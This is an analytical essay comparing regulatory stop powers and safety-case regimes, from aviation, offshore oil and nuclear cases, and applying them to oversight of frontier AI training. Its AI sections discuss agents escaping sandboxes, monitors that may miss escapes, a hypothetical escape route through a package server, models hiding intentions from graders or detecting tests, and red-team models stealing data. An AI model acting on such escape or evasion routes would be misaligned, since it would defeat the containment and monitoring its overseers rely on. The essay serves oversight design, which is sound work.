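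A public warning can make a bank fail, but warning that an AI model is dangerous does not usually make it more dangerous, unless the warning tells attackers how to exploit it. AI evaluators, whom Anthropic has compared with bank examiners, therefore have less reason to keep their concerns private. But if hospitals and businesses came to depend on one model, its evaluators might be as reluctant to stop it as FINMA was to close Credit Suisse. Companies could reduce this problem by keeping an older, safer model ready and regularly practising the switch to it.

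### Boeing 737 MAX: inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The agency has long delegated some of the checking to manufacturers' own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid and managed these employees and, since 2009, had also selected them. They could delay an approval by refusing to sign, but their promotions depended on Boeing, which wanted the approval.

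The FAA delegated more certification work to Boeing as the 737 MAX project went on. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA initially gave Boeing responsibility for 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

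The House Transportation Committee found evidence of pressure on the delegated staff in an investigation published in September 2020. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Several employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

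The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected, so moving the work back to the government would not have been enough if managers there also gave way.

The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying and relied on instructions to pilots while Boeing changed the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and European regulators did so the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two crashes were similar. It then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

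Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The main changes were:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and its own safety advisers must be able to speak with them directly.
- Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and about later changes to them.
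- The FAA must review the assumptions behind critical design features before it delegates the checking.

The law made it easier for staff to report pressure, but it kept delegation, and Boeing still pays them. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish these employees through their pay or by laying them off.

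The FAA has since acted faster. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and later limited Boeing's production. Nobody died, so the agency was willing to act on less harm than in 2018. However, the earlier crashes had given the FAA much more to lose by hesitating, and an AI evaluator should not need a disaster before it is willing to act quickly.

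Boeing's delegated staff are closer to an AI company's internal safety team than to an outside evaluator such as METR. But they had the backing of a government agency that could refuse the design. An AI company's safety staff have no such agency to turn to, so pressure from managers could do even more damage. The FAA can also ground every copy of an aircraft, whereas no regulator can recall a model once its weights are public.

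### What separated the powers that inspectors used

Range officers and the FDA can act when information is missing, but the NRC wanted proof of a leak, and the FAA waited for evidence that connected two crashes. If inspectors require proof before stopping work, a company that controls the evidence can avoid a stop by not looking for faults or not reporting them.

Regulators also seem to find a power easier to use when they use it often. The FDA imposes holds every year, so one more is not a major event. The NRC had ordered only one shutdown, and an engineer there told the Inspector General that such an order would give a company a "black eye". An evaluator could gain experience by ordering small restrictions and regularly practising a full halt.

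The NRC and the FAA were far firmer once work had stopped, because the company then had to justify restarting, whereas before the stop an official had to justify interrupting a business. An outside authority that finds it hard to order a long halt might therefore order a short one and require the company to justify resuming work.

Secure funding does not explain why the FDA, FINMA and the NRC used their powers so differently. Industry fees paid for much of the FDA's work on drugs, nearly all of FINMA's budget, and $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget for 2004. No single company could withhold these fees to punish an inspector. Pooled funding would therefore not be enough for an AI evaluator, which also needs a workable standard of proof and a way to order a stop without causing a crisis.

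Five cases cannot establish what causes inspectors to act, particularly since three of them are famous because something went wrong. Even where inspectors never used the power to stop work, it may have led companies to comply, as most of the high-risk nuclear plants did in 2001.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who can dismiss or override | If nobody acts | How often the power is used | What went right or wrong |
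|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer | The government, with some costs reimbursed by launch companies | Senior range officials, who approve exceptions before launch; the launch company cannot override | The rocket keeps flying, unless an onboard computer ends the flight | Rarely, but whenever a rocket breaks a flight rule | Officers destroyed Firefly's rocket safely; lost data ended a good Rocket Lab flight in New Zealand |
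| Data monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor can reject its advice | The trial continues | Occasionally | Pfizer stopped its torcetrapib trial almost at once |
| FDA clinical hold | The government and industry fees | More senior FDA officials | A new trial starts after 30 days; a suspended one stays stopped | About 9% of new applications in one year | Missing information is enough for a hold, but holds are often secret |
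| NRC at Davis-Besse | Mostly industry fees | NRC managers and commissioners | The reactor keeps running | One shutdown order to an operating plant in 28 years | The NRC dropped its order while acid was eating through the reactor's lid |
| FINMA at Credit Suisse | The financial industry, through compulsory charges | The government appoints its board; courts can overturn its orders | The bank stays open | Frequent warnings and restrictions, but no forced closure | The bank met its formal requirements and still collapsed |
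| Boeing's delegated staff and the FAA | Boeing pays its staff; the government pays the FAA | Boeing managed its staff; FAA managers could overrule their own experts | A new design stays unapproved; an approved aircraft keeps flying | The FAA grounded the MAX in 2019 and some MAX 9s in 2024 | The FAA grounded the MAX only after a second fatal crash |

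## Safety cases, where the operator must show safety first

Under a safety-case regime, the operator must argue in writing that its work is safe enough, and may not start until a regulator accepts the argument. A stop authority instead lets work continue until someone objects, so the operator has to justify the work only when it wants to restart after a shutdown.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the context is part of the claim, a case for a model that only answers questions does not cover the same model once it can run programs and use the internet.

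### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to train an AI agent by letting it practise hacking in a sandbox. The regulator requires that the agent reach an outside system in fewer than 1 in 10,000 practice sessions (an illustrative figure).

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent reaches an outside system in fewer than 1 session in 10,000 | The two claims below, taken together |
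| First supporting claim | The agent gets out of the sandbox in at most 1 session in 1,000 | 3,000 test sessions without an escape |
| Second supporting claim | Monitors stop at least 95% of escapes before the agent reaches anything | The monitors stopped all 60 escapes that testers staged |

The two lower figures follow from the 3/n rule for clean test runs. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/20 gives 1/20,000, which is within the limit. The multiplication assumes the sandbox and the monitors fail independently, but an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection.

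An outside red team then discovers that the agent can send requests to the internet through a server that stores software packages for the sandbox. No agent had tried this in the 3,000 sessions. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater, because it removes the support for a claim. The escape rate is now unknown, and for an agent that knows the route it could be close to 1. If the agent escaped the sandbox in every session, the monitors would let it through in up to 1 session in 20, which is 500 times the limit. The second claim may also lose its support if the monitors don't read that server's traffic.

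The company can close the route and test again, but the training cannot start in the meantime. Under a stop authority, the training would already be running. The red team would have to persuade someone that the agent was likely enough to find the route, and the harm serious enough, to justify interrupting the training.

### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The leak exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. The manager of the neighbouring Claymore platform hesitated to stop production without consulting the company onshore, so Claymore kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire.

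Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Government inspectors had visited the platform weeks before the disaster, but he considered their inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. In 1990 Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to take over offshore safety regulation from the department.

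The government introduced the first safety-case regulations in 1992. After a transitional period that ended in November 1995, operating an installation without an accepted case became a crime.

### How acceptance works offshore

The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, normally require the operator of a new production platform to submit its safety case at least six months before starting work. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each is, and taken suitable measures against it. It must also show that the company's management can keep those measures working.

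Regulators seem to get most of their results by asking questions. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 its assessors had sent operators 13 notes about problems that ruled out acceptance and 575 about problems that might rule it out. Operators had resolved most of these problems by then. Some installed new equipment, and others improved the fire protection on escape routes or redid their risk assessments.

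After its safety case is accepted, the operator must follow the safety procedures in it, review it at least every five years, and get acceptance again before a material change, usually with three months' notice. The regulator can demand revisions, giving reasons and at least 28 days to comply. If it does not accept the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating.

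The regulator must accept the safety case for an installation as a whole, but work that operators repeat has a lighter procedure. An operator that wants to drill another well sends a notice 21 days ahead and may begin unless the regulator objects. An AI regulator could likewise require a full safety case for a new kind of training run and only a notice for each smaller run of that kind.

### Hold points at nuclear sites

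Much of the evidence that a nuclear reactor will run safely comes from building and testing it, so a company can't prove the reactor safe before construction. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore gives permission in stages. It has licensed a new power station at Sizewell C in Suffolk, but The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence* reports that the licence did not permit nuclear-related construction to begin. ONR can require the company to ask for permission before starting that work.

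A hold point is a named step that the company may not take without consent. The standard licence conditions let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) specify such a step or direct a site not to continue with an activity. According to ONR guidance, only a formal consent releases the hold. ONR specialists assess the company's case and inspect the site before advising on the decision. Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook*, the regulator can also withdraw a consent later.

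British reactors also need consent to restart after periodic inspection shutdowns. In March 2018 EDF Energy shut down a reactor at Hunterston in Scotland and found an estimated 370 cracks in its graphite core, more than the 350 the safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when ONR accepted a new case and allowed it to run for about six months. ONR did not have to prove that the cracks were dangerous, whereas the American regulator at Davis-Besse had believed it needed proof of a leak. EDF bore the cost of more than two years of uncertainty.

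AI companies could have hold points before they start a large training run, give an agent internet access, let employees use a model or release it to the public. Each hold point would require only the evidence available at that stage.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, had led the official review of the accident.

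BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft in 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which describes the case as the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had lain dormant for years. There had also been a warning in November 2004, while the work was still under way, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

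The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear when it presented the work to the ministry. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

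The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed employee to the decisive meeting, and supported BAE's work without reading its reports. QinetiQ could have noticed the open hazards by reading the documents. Its separation from BAE achieved nothing because nobody required it to show any work of its own. An AI evaluator that only countersigns a company's case could fail in the same way.

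The ministry was also judging the safety of its own aircraft, because no outside regulator had to accept the case. The government responded by creating the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, which is part of the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft.

### Whether safety cases encourage people to fool themselves

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that the format of safety cases is partly to blame for their flaws, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then be more likely to notice what could go wrong.

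Haddon-Cave had a similar concern but wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to the dangers. A presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and rejected the new name.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a company will want a favourable answer under any system of approval. A written argument at least shows which claims the company relies on, so a critic can attack them one at a time. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers in system safety, want authors themselves to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and record how they dealt with each. This answers much of Leveson's objection, but authors in a hurry will tend to record the defeaters they can easily dismiss, so someone with a reason to find the others has to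 look for them.

### Whether the regimes prevent accidents

The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is encouraging but weak. For its 1995 evaluation, the Health and Safety Executive examined 13 installations whose cases contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. Estimated deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

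These figures came from risk models in the operators' own safety cases, not from counts of actual deaths. The HSE also cautioned that other laws, new technology and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed. When researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

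Managers generally supported the idea of a safety case but complained about the paperwork. One drilling company had to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. The researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The government had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, mostly from fewer small accidents.

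Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a safety-case regime works. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and a new regime halves the rate. The chance of a decade without a major accident would rise from 37% (e⁻¹) to 61% (e⁻⁰·⁵). Such a decade would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely if the regime worked as if it did nothing.

Comparisons between countries offer some further support. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the British government asked a panel led by Geoffrey Maitland, an engineering professor, to examine Britain's own rules. According to a 2020 review by the Health and Safety Executive, the panel considered the British regime robust on the whole and found that it had features the American one had lacked. The Executive also found that changes made to the regime in 2015 had not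 in themselves improved protection for workers, so adding requirements to an established regime may achieve little.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

For several years, researchers have proposed safety cases for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from AISI and Redwood Research sketched a safety case for an agent that might be working against its developer. A red team would modify a model so that it tried to steal data in a copy of the agent's working environment, and the case would depend on whether the safeguards stopped it.

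OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face breach. Its August pause had already worked somewhat like a hold point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company wanted to learn more about the model's behaviour from smaller runs before starting the largest one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or reactors.

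The guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend the following measures, among others:

- Developers set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block progress if it exceeds them.
- Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions.
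- Red teams attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, including stored copies of web pages.
- Developers keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

These measures apply only to reinforcement learning, so a safety case based on them would not cover a model's later use by staff or customers. They do add an emergency stop, which should pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

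### Who would accept or reject an AI company's case

OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that each of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews. The veto is a stronger safeguard than a majority vote because one manager could stop a run that all the others wanted. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and most would share in its success.

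By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says an internal advisory group may take part in these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice.

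The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise to examine such a case but no power to reject it. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The four outside groups that OpenAI invited in November cannot reject a case either, although OpenAI, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, describes their work as complementing its safety cases. As of early December 2026, no one outside OpenAI was known to have the right to reject one of its cases.

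OpenAI has therefore adopted the written safety case, but without the outside acceptance that gives such a case legal force offshore and at nuclear sites. The Nimrod had a similar arrangement, in which the organisation that wanted to fly the aircraft also decided whether the case was good enough. Safety cases may still improve OpenAI's decisions, because managers who must defend a case in writing may notice gaps they would otherwise miss.

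### The two designs compared

| | Stop authority | Safety-case regime |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The overseer must show danger | The operator must show safety |
| If nobody acts | Work continues | Work does not start |
| Workload | Concentrated on suspected faults | A full case for every system covered, and more work after each material change |
| Speed | Hours, once someone has noticed the danger | Months of preparation and review |
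| Easiest form of capture | The overseer stays silent | The regulator accepts a weak case |
| Use in an emergency | Well suited | Needs a separate power to stop |

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. In the earlier example, a system that passed its tests still had a 1.7% chance of being dangerous, which was 17 times too high if a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Under a stop authority, that system runs unless an evaluator intervenes. Under a safety-case regime, the company couldn't run it without evidence strong enough to reduce the 1.7% figure 17-fold. Such a regime will also delay some safe systems, perhaps for a long time, because their makers can't prove them safe.

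Safety cases create much more work for both operators and regulators. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that operators submitted 215 cases for the first deadline in 1993, and the regulator had about two years to assess them, or roughly nine a month. There are far fewer AI developers, but they change their models more often than oil companies rebuild platforms. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing the newer Astra in September. The six-month lead time required for a new platform would have been longer than the gap between them.

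To avoid such delays, developers would probably write safety cases broad enough to cover many versions of a model. That is reasonable if each case states its limits, such as which tools the model can use and what scores it must reach on certain tests. A version outside those limits would have to be accepted separately. If the limits were vague, a company could use an old case to justify a version with new dangers.

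Stop authorities and safety-case regimes are both open to capture, but a lenient decision leaves better evidence in a safety-case regime. A regulator that accepts a bad case has to sign an approval, which investigators can later compare with the case itself, whereas a stop authority that does nothing may leave no record. The company still writes the case and knows more than the regulator, so it can hide a weakness in thousands of pages.

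Governments can also relax the standard without abolishing the regime. A recent review criticised British nuclear regulation as disproportionate, and ONR has started revising its guidance. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* says that risks which might now block a licence could become acceptable. The old standard may well have been too strict, but an AI regulator would face the same pressure whether or not its standard was too strict.

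A safety case is little help when a system that already has permission does something nobody predicted. British safety inspectors therefore have a separate power to stop dangerous activities. If they believe an activity risks serious injury, they can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect immediately and stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it. An AI regulator would need the power to accept or reject safety cases, to deal with foreseeable dangers, and the power to order an emergency stop, to limit the damage from the rest.

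### An outside red team as the challenger

In a safety-case regime, an outside red team could try to disprove the company's safety claims before the regulator decides. The regulator would assign the team and pay it from a pooled fund. The team would receive the draft case, the evidence and enough access to test each important claim. For each defeater, meaning a finding that undermines a claim, the team would state which claim had failed, how to reproduce the failure and what evidence would resolve it. The company would have to respond to each defeater, and before accepting the case the regulator would have to explain in writing why any that remained did not matter.

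This makes the red team's job easier than a stop authority would. The team only has to show that a claim the company relies on is false. In the sandbox example, a single successful request through the package server would be enough. The team doesn't have to estimate how much harm a model will do in the world, which test results rarely show.

Offshore operators already use independent verifiers, but these are in a weaker position than a red team with the power to halt a system. The operator sets up the verification scheme, including the criteria for choosing the verifier. The verifier examines equipment that could cause or prevent a major accident and reports to the operator. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the scheme and consider them before submitting its safety case, but the 2015 regulations do not require the verifier to approve that case. If an AI red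 team sent its findings straight to the regulator, the company could not soften them first.

Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI is close to the right form, because Apollo is testing four specific claims about whether models subvert their developer. However, OpenAI does not have to delay anything until Apollo finishes. A challenger would also need to hear from employees who doubt the safety case, but OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview.

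A challenger could approve a safety case without reading it, as QinetiQ did. The regulator could guard against this by planting a few errors in the challenger's copy and requiring the challenger to list the claims it did not test.

It could also fail in the opposite way, by repeatedly raising small objections to delay a company it dislikes. The HSE ranked its notes by whether the problem had to be resolved before acceptance, and an AI regulator could rank defeaters the same way. A flaw in a minor claim would then require a correction, while a flaw that invalidated the top claim would stop the model from proceeding.

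No regulator accepts AI safety cases yet, but a company could adopt part of this arrangement by contract. It could promise not to start a training run while a defeater of the safety case's top claim remains unresolved, and let someone outside the company decide whether the company's answer is good enough. The red team would then have a narrow power to block training, limited to claims the company had chosen to make.
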